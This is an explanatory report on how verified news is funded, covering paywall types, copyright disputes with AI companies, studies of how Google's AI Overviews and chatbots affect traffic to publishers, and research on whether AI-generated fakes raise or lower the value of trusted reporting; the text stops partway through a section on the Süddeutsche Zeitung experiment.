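# Paywalls, subscriptions and access to verified news in the age of AI

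## How verified news is paid for, and the argument that it will close

Verified news is reporting that a newsroom has fact-checked and takes public responsibility for. Publishers once gave away most of their online reporting and relied on advertising for income. Many have since put up paywalls, which restrict some or all of their articles to paying readers. AI has brought two further changes since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Search engines and chatbots now answer questions about the news with machine summaries, which AI writes from other people's pages, so readers may never visit the publisher. AI has also made convincing fakes easy to produce. Some people in the industry expect these two changes to push verified news behind paywalls and leave everyone who does not pay with worse information. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the economics of news, which were already unusual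 long before AI.

### An expensive first copy

The New York Times spent more than $2 billion in 2025 to produce nearly half a million articles, photographs, videos and podcasts, according to its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to news executives in June 2026. That averages about $4,000 each, though the average covers everything from a snapshot to a war investigation, and Sulzberger was making a case against AI companies. Even so, nearly all of the cost comes before anyone sees the work, and showing a finished article to one more reader costs almost nothing.

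A million people can read an article without using it up. Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable when a seller cannot keep it from people who do not pay. A good with both properties, such as street lighting, is a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. News fits this definition only partly. A publisher can keep an article from people who do not pay, but not the facts in it, because subscribers talk, rivals rewrite the story and copyright does not cover facts. In an interview with ProMarket, an economics publication, the Stanford economist James Hamilton described a reporter who spends six months finding out what is going on inside a regulatory agency, only for somebody else to start repurposing the work five minutes after publication.

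Much of the benefit goes to people who never read the article. Hamilton's example is a Washington Post series on shootings by the Washington police. The series cost the paper $400,000. The police chief retrained the force, and fatal shootings fell from 12 to 4 the next year. Hamilton values each life at $9 million, the US budget office's figure, subtracts $4 million for the training, and estimates about $150 of benefit for every dollar the Post spent. The round numbers in the interview give a figure closer to $170. Some of the drop may have had other causes, although the chief credited the series. The people who survived did not know they had benefited from the series, and the Post had no way to charge them for it.

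Advertising income can fall far short of what an investigation costs. In June 2016 Mother Jones, a nonprofit American magazine, published a 35,000-word investigation by Shane Bauer, a reporter who had worked for four months as a guard in a private prison. The project took more than 18 months, including over a year of further reporting, fact-checking, video production and legal review, and involved more than a dozen other staff. Mother Jones (2016) put the cost at roughly $350,000 and the income from banner advertisements on the article at about $5,000. More than a million people read it, so the magazine spent about 35 cents per reader and earned about half a cent from the banners. The magazine thought that more intrusive advertisements might have doubled or tripled the income, which would still have covered less than a twentieth of the cost.

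The Washington Post, CNN and NPR picked up Bauer's story, which each could report for a small fraction of what the investigation had cost. The magazine did not mind, since it wanted the reporting to have an effect, and that August the Justice Department announced that it would stop contracting with private prisons. But the wide coverage did not pay the magazine's salaries. Three foundations had supported its criminal justice reporting, and for future projects it turned to its readers, estimating that 2,000 people giving $15 a month would fund one such investigation a year. By late September 2,129 had signed up, but they gave just under $12 on average, so the appeal fell a little short of its target.

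Retelling of this kind is routine and fast. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything the main French news outlets published online in 2013, some 2.5 million documents. They sorted these into 25,000 stories and traced each story to the outlet that broke it. In a quarter of cases, another outlet published the story in under four minutes. Only 32.6% of the text was original. Some of the rest was agency copy that the outlets had paid for. When they copied from a competitor, they rarely credited it; only 3.4% of documents named the competitor as the source. The true extent of copying was larger, because the software detected only identical strings of text, not reworded passages.

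Readers partly made up for this by favoring original text. The researchers estimate that it drew between 45% and 61% of the readership, though it made up only a third of what the outlets published. Copies also typically reproduced less than a tenth of the article they drew on, so readers who wanted the full account had a reason to find the original. This correction depends on people browsing several outlets and noticing which one has the fullest account, and they may do less of that if they can read a machine summary.

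Many publishers still carry the same facts. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a market in which AI companies would pay publishers for the information they use. In its data, the average cited news fact appeared at 22.4 publishers. One filed first, and the others did their own reporting or repeated the fact. Filing first does not guarantee an audience, either. After the attack on Heaton Park Synagogue in Manchester in 2025, the Manchester Evening News had 28 journalists working in the newsroom and at the scene, and more than 10,000 websites linked to its reporting. Its editor, Sarah Lester, says the coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results, below international titles running agency copy (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*). Google later apologised.

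### What copyright covers

Copyright protects an article's language, structure and creative choices, but anyone may restate its facts. The Delhi High Court applied that distinction to AI in 2026, when it refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. The judge accepted that ANI could own copyright in its reports, but took the preliminary view that ChatGPT's answers gave the same information without reproducing a substantial part of ANI's wording (Hussain, 2026, *When Journalism Became ANI's Weakness Against OpenAI*). The trial is still to come.

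A summary can still copy protected expression. Publishers suing the AI company Cohere gave a US court 75 examples of summaries that they said often mirrored their writing as well as their facts. The court refused to dismiss the claim, according to the law firm Miller Johnson (2025). Copying an article in order to summarise it may itself infringe. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* describes a narrow way to avoid infringement entirely, in which the system takes only facts from the page, makes no temporary copy of a substantial portion of it, and produces a text that is not substantially similar to the original.

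The dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI raises much the same issue. In a September 2026 motion, OpenAI argued that publishers cannot claim exclusive rights over the facts they publish, a position summarised in the title of MLex's *OpenAI says news publishers can't own facts in US copyright case* (2026). Sulzberger argues that a chatbot can supply those facts only because the company first copied whole articles. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the judge had yet to rule at the start of November. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party, asked to tell the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. A victory for the Times could make AI companies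 pay for copying articles, but it would not give newspapers ownership of the facts they report, such as a minister's resignation.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Because facts themselves have so little protection, publishers have usually sold something alongside them. Newspapers sold their readers' attention to advertisers. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) call this arrangement a "peculiar, but workable, solution" to the public-good problem. Hamilton told ProMarket that American newspapers once got about 80% of their revenue from advertising and 20% from subscriptions.

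Each extra reader brings in a little advertising money and costs almost nothing to serve, so a publisher that depends on advertising wants as many readers as possible, including people who would never pay. Hamilton traces the politically independent American newspaper to this pressure. In the 1870s and 1880s, expensive high-speed presses made it profitable to drop party affiliation and spread the cost over readers of both parties. But advertisers pay for attention regardless of how a publisher attracts it. Spending 18 months on an investigation doesn't raise what it earns per view, and entertainment is usually cheaper to make.

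A subscription rewards a publisher for whatever readers would miss if it stopped, which may be investigations, expert coverage of an industry or, equally, the crossword. It gives the publisher a reason to be better than the free alternatives, but it brings in money only by excluding people who don't subscribe. It also reduces advertising revenue, because a paywall turns away readers whose attention the publisher could have sold. Axios' *News companies reverse course on hard subscriptions* (2024) described publishers loosening their paywalls after learning this. They had to spend on premium articles well before subscribers paid them back, and putting previously free articles behind a paywall cut advertising revenue without attracting enough subscribers.

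The balance between advertising and subscriptions has shifted because newspaper advertising has, by Sulzberger's account, fallen by 80% over two decades. Search engines and social networks took much of the money. For a long time they also sent publishers referrals, which are visits that come through a link on another service, and publishers could show those visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions. Free news came to depend heavily on these visits. Donations, grants, wealthy owners and public funds also support news, but most commercial publishers rely on some mix of advertising and subscriptions.

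### Kinds of wall

The mixture of free and paid articles depends on the type of paywall. A hard paywall shows non-paying readers little more than a headline and a few lines. A metered paywall lets everyone read a fixed number of articles for free, usually each month, before they have to pay. A "freemium" paywall leaves some articles free and restricts others to paying readers. The Manchester Evening News uses this model and leaves breaking news and public-interest reporting free, although Lester acknowledges, in Abu-Fadel's account, that this can weaken the reason to subscribe.

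With a registration wall, a publisher asks readers to create a free account. The publisher learns who its readers are, which may help it sell advertising now and subscriptions later, but it risks driving some of them away. *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that The Verge, a technology site, planned to test a strict version on some of its readers in October 2026. Readers in the test who did not register would be unable to use the site.

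Many publishers now use software to adjust the paywall to each reader. According to *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, The Wall Street Journal's software estimates how likely a visitor is to subscribe and varies the amount of free access accordingly. The same article can therefore be free for one reader and blocked for another at the same time.

The American group Advance Local, whose sites include Cleveland.com and NJ.com, has tried most of these designs, as Ponsford (2026) describes in *How Advance Local went from zero to 250,000 paid online subs*. It began with a loose meter of 100 free articles a month. Later its editors chose which articles to reserve for subscribers, and then software did. About two years ago the group switched to software that uses mainly the reader, not the article, to decide whether to show a paywall, a registration wall or only advertisements.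 It now has 250,000 paying digital subscribers and about nine million registered users, which means about 35 registered users do not pay for every one who does.

The simple meter is also becoming rare elsewhere. Among 35 publishers in FT Strategies' *The Evolution of Paywalls, Pricing, and Trials in the News Industry*, the share using one fell from 35% to 9%, while hard and adjustable paywalls became more common and only 6% of the publishers stayed free. The sample is small, comes from a consultancy that advises publishers on subscriptions, and offers little evidence about news outside the press. The Reuters Institute's older *Pay Models in European News* surveyed 171 news organisations in six countries and found that most newspapers charged for at least some articles and that every broadcaster was free.

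### The argument in five steps

The journalist Sara Morrison made an early, blunt version of the argument in *You'll get what you pay for*, published at the end of 2024. Vox and The Verge had just introduced paywalls, and CNN and Reuters had announced theirs. Morrison, whom Vox had laid off and who by then worked for a paywalled publication, saw two reasons for other publishers to follow. Search engines and social networks were sending them fewer visitors, and AI-written junk was damaging the reputation of free content, so readers would come to see a price as a sign of quality. She predicted that people who could not or would not pay would be left with the few remaining free sites, scraps from the paywalled ones and a growing amount of junk. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

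1. Machine summaries take the visits that pay for free news. This fails if people who see a summary still click through about as often as before, or if summaries bring publishers enough new readers to make up the loss.
2. Fakes make verified reporting more valuable to those who can recognise it. This fails if a flood of fakes leads people to distrust all news alike.
3. Publishers therefore earn more by charging. This fails wherever a wall loses more in advertising than it gains in subscriptions.
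4. Charging keeps people who do not pay away from the reporting. This fails if the substance gets out anyway, through rivals' rewrites or machine summaries.
5. Nothing else gives those people equally reliable news. One good free source that they actually use, such as a public broadcaster, would be enough to break this step.

Lost visits and fakes that cost little to make separately push publishers towards charging, so the argument could hold with only one of them. But its last three steps must all be true, and AI must make a difference. Advertising was shrinking long before ChatGPT, and a publisher that would have introduced a paywall anyway is no evidence for the argument. SFGate, a Californian news site, is a more ambiguous case. It introduced its first paid product, an app without advertisements, while its traffic was falling sharply (Tobitt, 2026, *SFGate creates paywalled ad-free app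 as website traffic tumbles*).

The third and fourth steps also conflict. If AI summaries repeat facts from behind a paywall, people who do not pay are better informed, but subscribers have less reason to keep paying. Past some point, the paywall no longer funds the reporting. In *Who really pays to produce information?*, former Los Angeles Times reporter Matt Pearce worries more about that outcome than about a press closed behind paywalls. He compares AI to a robot that gathers honey quickly and cheaply by smashing the hives, leaving no honey to collect the next time.

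## Do machine summaries replace visits to news sites?

Publishers say that machine summaries are already reducing their traffic, which is consistent with the argument's first step. Google says that its summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages. Both could be right, because the same summary can lose one publisher a visit and bring another a reader it would not otherwise have had. The consequences for free news depend on which effect is larger, and for which publishers.

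### From a query to an answer

Most people come across machine summaries in Google's AI Overviews, which appear unrequested among ordinary search results. Google made them a standard part of American search in May 2024, and in 2025 it said more than 2 billion people saw them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains how they work, relying largely on Google's own description. After someone enters a query, Google's software estimates whether a summary would add anything to the usual list of links and whether it is likely to be good. If so, the software finds relevant pages using Google's normal ranking systems. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes an answer from those pages and links to them. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Chatbots that can search the web work in much the same way, but their readers may never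 see a page of search results.

A publisher can lose visits if the summary tells readers enough or pushes the publisher's own link down the page, where fewer people look. But it can also gain visits. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so a small newspaper that usually ranks too low to be noticed might get a link at the top. And if summaries make searching more pleasant, people may search more, which could bring publishers more visits even if a smaller share of searches ends in a click.

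A summary can reduce visits to a publisher by satisfying the reader (the substitution effect), but the service showing it can also increase visits by leading people to news they would not otherwise have found (the expansion effect). Researchers first debated these effects in relation to news aggregators such as Google News, which shows headlines and short extracts from many publishers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that most of the evidence pointed to expansion. When Associated Press articles disappeared from Google News, other publishers lost traffic too, and when Google News became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) adds that aggregators seem to help less-visited outlets in particular, but that research on extracts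 more broadly, including song clips on TikTok, has found effects in both directions.

An AI Overview often contains the answer that the reader would have opened the article to find, whereas Google News shows a headline and a line of text that serve as a free advertisement for the article.

### Clicks with and without a summary

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew obtained the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025, which included 68,879 Google searches, and ran the same searches again in April to see which ones produced a summary. About 18% did, and the typical summary was 67 words long. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one. They stopped browsing altogether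 after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without.

The summaries may not account for all of that difference of nearly half, because they appear more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a single word may be looking for a particular website and would have clicked anyway. The summaries may also have changed between March, when people searched, and April, when Pew checked.

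Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For 396 of them, Google stayed the same. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The first two groups made about 70,000 searches over two weeks, and more than 95% of participants in those groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding clicks on ads.

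| Type of search | Ordinary Google | AI Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Triggers one at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Triggers one lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Does not trigger one | 0.63 | 0.66 |

AI Overviews cut clicks by 38% where they appeared, or by 39.8% in a later account of the experiment by Agarwal and Sen. More than 80% of the overviews were at the top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the loss. When an overview was at the top, the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks. Google doesn't place overviews at random, so the difference between top and bottom placement may partly reflect the kinds of question people were asking.

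In the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews did not search more often. When they clicked through to a website, they stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave at once, although Google has said that the visits it now sends are of higher quality. Links inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. People who went without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. Clicks on ads sold by Google did not measurably change either, though this estimate was less precise.

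The numbers also suggest that Pew's comparison was not far off. In ordinary Google, searches that triggered an overview drew far fewer clicks than the others, 0.38 against 0.63. Once the extension removed the overviews, the gap almost closed, to 0.61 against 0.66. The two kinds of search would therefore have drawn about as many clicks as each other, at least in this group of people. (Pew's click rates are much lower overall partly because it counted only the next page that each person visited.)

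Agarwal and Sen's experiment is good evidence that AI Overviews replace visits to websites in general. It is weaker evidence about news, because they counted clicks to every kind of site and had not yet separated their results by type of query. Their participants came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and the experiment covered only desktop computers, although many people read news on their phones.

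### Wikipedia's lost visitors

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia to study the effects of a nationwide change to Google, which an experiment with a thousand people can miss. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. They took about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 that exist in both English and French, and compared the monthly visits each version received from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

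This design, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more the English articles lost than their counterparts, assuming the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the model, expected visits equal exp(*a* + *m* + *β*), where *a* represents each article's popularity in each language, *m* represents changes shared by both languages in a given month, and *β* applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. The estimate of *β* against German was −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) − 1 is a fall of 5.45%. Against French, the fall was 4.82%. Together, these come to roughly 100 million fewer visits a month.

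An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, the figure Xu and colleagues quote, but the October 2026 revision puts it much lower. The revised estimates are only moderately secure. They remain statistically distinguishable from zero if the English and German editions drifted apart after May 2024 by up to 40% of the largest shift between them before then. For French, the limit is 35%. A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, but the researchers trust it less because the readers differ more and the period was shorter.

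The Wikipedia figure is much smaller than 38% partly because it averages over readers in countries without AI Overviews, other search engines and the many searches that produced no summary. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, their visits from search would have dropped by about 13%. Wikipedia is also one of the sites that AI Overviews cite most, so it had a better chance than most of regaining visits through links. Reddit, which Google also cites heavily, may have done so. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a separate study that found more comments, from more people, in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. So the expansion effect seems to exist for some sites, but there is no comparable result for a newspaper.

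### People who start with a chatbot

Chatbots can reduce visits at an earlier stage, by replacing the search that might have led to a news site. Padilla and colleagues studied 2,041 American households that started using chatbots such as ChatGPT at different times between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared the browsing of households that had already started with that of households that had not yet started. Searches changed little at first, but from about 20 weeks after starting, the adopters made 22% fewer searches than they otherwise would have.

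The effect on websites depended on their size. Visits to the 500 largest sites did not fall, but visits to all the others fell by 26%, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. With the cutoff at the 1,000 largest sites instead, visits to the rest fell by 44%, and the evidence was firmer. Small sites depend more on search, whereas people often go to large ones directly.

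The study by Padilla and colleagues does not show that chatbots harm local papers. It used visits to news, email and shopping sites to measure how active each household was online, assuming that chatbots left these visits unchanged. That was reasonable in 2023, when almost no chatbot could look up current events. Padilla and colleagues tested the assumption and found no significant effect, but they pooled the three kinds of site, and the standard error was larger than the average amount of such browsing, so the test could easily have missed a large change in news reading.

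The best information on who uses chatbots to find news comes from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The 2026 edition covers 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. The polling company YouGov questioned them online in January and February 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*. The samples match each country's population by age, gender and region, but they represent people who are online better than people who aren't. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, they represent mainly younger English speakers. The institute advises against treating differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful.

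The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was lowest in the United Kingdom, at 4%, and did not grow in the United States, France or Germany. These numbers are too small to explain a large loss of traffic so far, but these users matter to publishers. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) classes 38% of them as "news lovers", its most avid group of readers, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. News lovers are among the most likely to pay for news.

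Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original article, close to the 44% for search and above the 36% for social media. But because so few people use chatbots for news, these frequent clickers made up only 4% of everyone surveyed, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. People probably overstate how often they click. Pew's browsing records showed clicks on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, which is hard to reconcile with four in ten people clicking often, although Pew studied a different product and used a different measure.

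People who clicked through from chatbots, search and social media most often said they wanted more detail. Chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media) and were more likely to say they wanted to check the answer or find out more about its source. If chatbots become more accurate, some of those visits may disappear too. Chatbots' current accuracy also matters to people who never check the answers.

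### How often news meets a summary

Google shows far fewer AI Overviews for some kinds of news than for other searches. It often withholds them on sensitive or fast-changing subjects, and for breaking news it usually shows a row of publishers' articles instead. The Reuters Institute found that searches for the latest on the war in Iran brought up a row of articles, while searches for background could bring up an AI Overview.

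Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026, and less often on those about political subjects. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. Weeks earlier, Agarwal and Sen had found them on 42% of their participants' searches, but those were everyday searches on any subject. Trending searches are a better guide to news searches, though they also include plenty of sport and entertainment.

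A report that a minister has resigned therefore has more protection than an article explaining why. Chatbots also compete with explanatory articles. Asking follow-up questions is the most common way to use chatbots for news, reported by 42% of users, and many explanatory articles exist to answer such questions. These articles are also useful to publishers because they can keep drawing visitors from search for months, long after a news report is out of date.

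### Falling traffic and its other causes

Publishers have lost visits from search. Google's ordinary search results sent a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. In the United States the fall was 38%. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, whose members reported a smaller fall, with a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025. In that survey, one publisher reported a gain in visits from Google for every two that reported a decline.

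Declines in search traffic have hurt small publishers most. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which also draws on Chartbeat data, larger and more sophisticated publishers have offset part of the loss with more visits from emails and apps, and from people who go directly to the site or move between its pages.

Traffic figures alone can't show that AI caused any of the decline in visits to news sites. In the data behind *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), direct visits were already falling before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, so they can hardly explain that decline. Visits from search held steady until then and began to fall afterward, but Google also changed its ranking system that August.

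A simpler explanation for the earlier decline is that people want less news. In 2021, 59% of Digital News Report respondents said they were very or extremely interested in news. By 2026 that had fallen to just under 46%. Those who are still interested increasingly get their news elsewhere. Social media and video networks now reach 54% of people with news, compared with 51% for publishers' own websites and apps. The Reuters Institute also found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of people watching news videos on publishers' sites fell by five percentage points, while it rose by seven on TikTok and five on Instagram.

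Google has also changed what it recommends in Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones that brings many publishers a lot of visits. Reach, the British company that owns the Manchester Evening News, told investors that its visits from Discover fell by 46% in the second half of 2025 and blamed a shift in the feed towards video and posts by ordinary users.

These causes act at different speeds. Interest in news fell by about a fifth over five years, which can explain a slow loss of readers but not a one-year fall of a third in visits from search. Changes in ranking can happen overnight, so they are a more plausible alternative to AI Overviews as an explanation for that drop. France may eventually help to distinguish the effects of ranking changes from those of AI Overviews. In March 2026 it was the only market in the survey where Google had not introduced AI Overviews, so steady traffic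 at a French newspaper such as Le Monde would be little evidence of their effect.

### The likely size of the loss

Nobody has yet published a randomised estimate for news sites alone, but the other studies allow a rough calculation. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each AI Overview reduced clicks to outside websites by 0.23. Overviews appeared on 42% of searches, so the average loss was about 0.1 clicks per search, or 15% of the clicks these websites would otherwise have received. If each overview removed as many clicks on the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected, where overviews appeared only 13.7% of the time, the loss would be about 5%.

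A publisher of breaking news is probably nearer the lower figure, and one that relies on explanatory articles or practical advice may be nearer the higher one or above it. Even 15% is less than half of the fall Chartbeat recorded, and AI Overviews were already appearing in the United States when Chartbeat's year began. Either something else caused much of that fall, or AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites, or visits from phones, more than the experiment suggests. The calculation also leaves out chatbots and AI Mode. The people Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode clicked through to websites much less than the others, but so many dropped out that the comparison is weak evidence.

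The effect on a publisher's total visits depends on how many of them come from search. If search visits fell by 15%, a site that gets 60% of its visits from search would lose 9% of its total, and one that gets 20% would lose 3%. This difference matters more than the average loss, because the same fall in search visits could seriously hurt a local site with few regular readers but barely affect a national newspaper with a popular app.

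The lost advertising income alone is modest. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns between about $9 and $31 in advertising per thousand page views, so losing a million visits would cost it at least $9,000 and perhaps $31,000. But visitors from search are also potential subscribers, and the Reuters Institute expects publishers to struggle more to increase income from readers as fewer new visitors arrive. This complicates the argument's third step, because the publishers with the most reason to replace lost advertising with subscriptions may also have the fewest new visitors to sell them to.

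## Do fakes lower or raise the value of trusted reporting?

Publishers that lose visitors from search could recover some of the lost revenue if their remaining readers came to value verified news more. The second step of the argument is that easily made fakes will have this effect. Economic theory offers equally good reasons to expect this effect and its opposite. When a German newspaper tested the question on its own readers, they trusted the paper slightly less afterward but used it slightly more.

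### The lemons argument

The economist George Akerlof set out the pessimistic case in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. Eventually there may be little for sale except lemons.

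News could go the same way. Suppose a reliable news service is worth €20 a month to a reader and an unreliable one €4, and that a reliable one costs €15 a month per subscriber to run. A reader who cannot tell them apart will pay only the average value, which is 20*s* + 4(1 − *s*) euros if a share *s* of the services are reliable. When 80% are reliable, the reader will pay €16.80, which covers the cost. Reliable services break even when the share is about 69%. If new unreliable services lower it to 50%, the reader will pay only €12, and the reliable services will lose money and close even though their work is as good as before.

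*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) raises the same possibility about AI. If readers can no longer tell true news from false, they may pay less for all news, and high-quality news may stop being viable because it costs more to produce.

But a newspaper, unlike a stranger selling a used car, has a brand name, and Akerlof listed brand names among the things that keep such markets working. Subscribers can cancel if a newspaper misleads them, so the publisher has a reason to protect its reputation. The lemons argument should therefore apply most strongly to unfamiliar websites and posts by strangers. It applies to a well-known newspaper only if readers doubt its reliability or someone else publishes under its name.

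NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 906 fake reports that posed as the work of real news organisations, including the German titles Der Spiegel and Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen*, describes them as part of Russian campaigns. One of the fakes was an article that the French magazine Le Point had never published, and NewsGuard found Google's AI Overview presenting it as true three days later. A subscriber can look for a suspicious article in the newspaper's own app, while someone who sees only a screenshot or a machine summary has less information for judging whether it is real.

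### The scarcity argument

By contrast, Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reasoned while reading about deepfakes before an election in 2024 that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. PinkNews' *AI fatigue may strengthen trust in news media* (2026) describes an annual industry report in which news leaders also expected the volume of misinformation and AI junk to strengthen support for the news media, though they have an obvious interest in believing this.

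Campante turned the intuition into a model with Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen. Readers in the model want accurate information, and their demand for an outlet falls as its error grows. The model measures error by its variance, the average squared distance between what the outlet reports and the truth. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the error variance of every ordinary outlet. A trusted outlet can check its material, so its error variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1 and is lower for outlets that check better.

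Suppose the trusted outlet starts with an error variance of 1 and its rival with 4. Fakes add Δ = 3 to the rival's variance, raising it to 7, but add only αΔ to the trusted outlet's. With α = 0.3, the trusted outlet's variance rises to 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. Readers are right to trust both outlets less, but the gap between them has widened from 3 to 5.1. In general, the gap grows by (1 − α)Δ, here 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the trusted outlet had no advantage in checking, α would be 1, the gap would stay at 3, and the outlet would only have become less accurate.

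The trusted outlet gains some readers because its lead over the free rival widens, but it loses others because its own error grows. For example, a reader of the free rival who would pay for the trusted outlet only if it were better by at least 4 now subscribes. Another reader, who gives up on any outlet whose error variance exceeds 1.5, stops reading the trusted outlet and now reads neither. The trusted outlet gains overall if more readers join than leave, which is why Campante and colleagues predict a gain only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

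The prediction also assumes that readers care about the difference between the two outlets' errors rather than their ratio. In the example, the rival's error was 4 times the trusted outlet's before the fakes and about 3.7 times afterwards, so a reader who compares ratios would see the trusted outlet's advantage shrink a little.

In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on lowering α. Higher-quality outlets spend more. Trustworthy outlets can then charge higher prices and still sell more, while the others have to cut their prices. If this is right, fakes give publishers a reason to charge, and the second step leads directly to the third.

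Akerlof's lemons argument assumes that buyers cannot identify the good seller. Campante's model differs mainly in assuming that readers know which outlet checks its material and are unsure only whether a particular report is accurate.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The four researchers tested the model with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper known for breaking the Panama Papers story. Hagemeister is a data scientist there. In 2024 the newspaper had a daily circulation of about 260,000 and 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025 it invited subscribers by email to take a short quiz, and showed the invitation in a pop-up to 1% of its website visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took part, about 94% already subscribed and nearly half were 60 or older.

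Software randomly assigned each person to one of two quizzes. In the AI quiz, participants saw three pairs of pictures, one real and one AI-generated in each pair, and had to say whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither was made by AI. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures and answering questions, but only the AI quiz required people to think about fakes.

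Participants who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. The control group got 88% right. On a scale from 0 (very easy) to 6 (very hard), people rated the AI quiz 4.7 and the control quiz 1.5.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 6, how problematic it was that people can now easily create realistic disinformation. Even in the control group, the average was about 5.5. The AI quiz raised the average by 0.22 points, or 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). It also reduced trust in all six news sources and platforms the researchers asked about.

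| Source | Trust in the control group (maximum 3) | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

Bild and Instagram lost more than twice as many points as Süddeutsche Zeitung, as the model would predict. But nearly everyone had given Süddeutsche Zeitung the top score, so its scores varied little, and measured in standard deviations it lost almost as much trust as Bild. The table is decent evidence that fakes reduce trust in all sources, but weaker evidence that they reduce it less for the trusted outlet.

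The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report points more clearly towards that second conclusion. Its survey found that trust in news overall had fallen far more than trust in individual brands. People asked about "the news" may be thinking of whatever they saw on their phones that morning rather than of a particular newspaper. The pattern fits a model in which known outlets suffer only part of the damage. The survey can't show that fakes caused the decline, since people also lose trust in the news for political reasons unrelated to AI.

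### Visits and cancellations

The researchers could also see what about 6,000 of the quiz-takers did on the newspaper's site. In the first three days, people who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits than the control group, after allowing for how often each person had visited before. They averaged 4.7 visits a day, so this amounts to about one extra visit every nine days.

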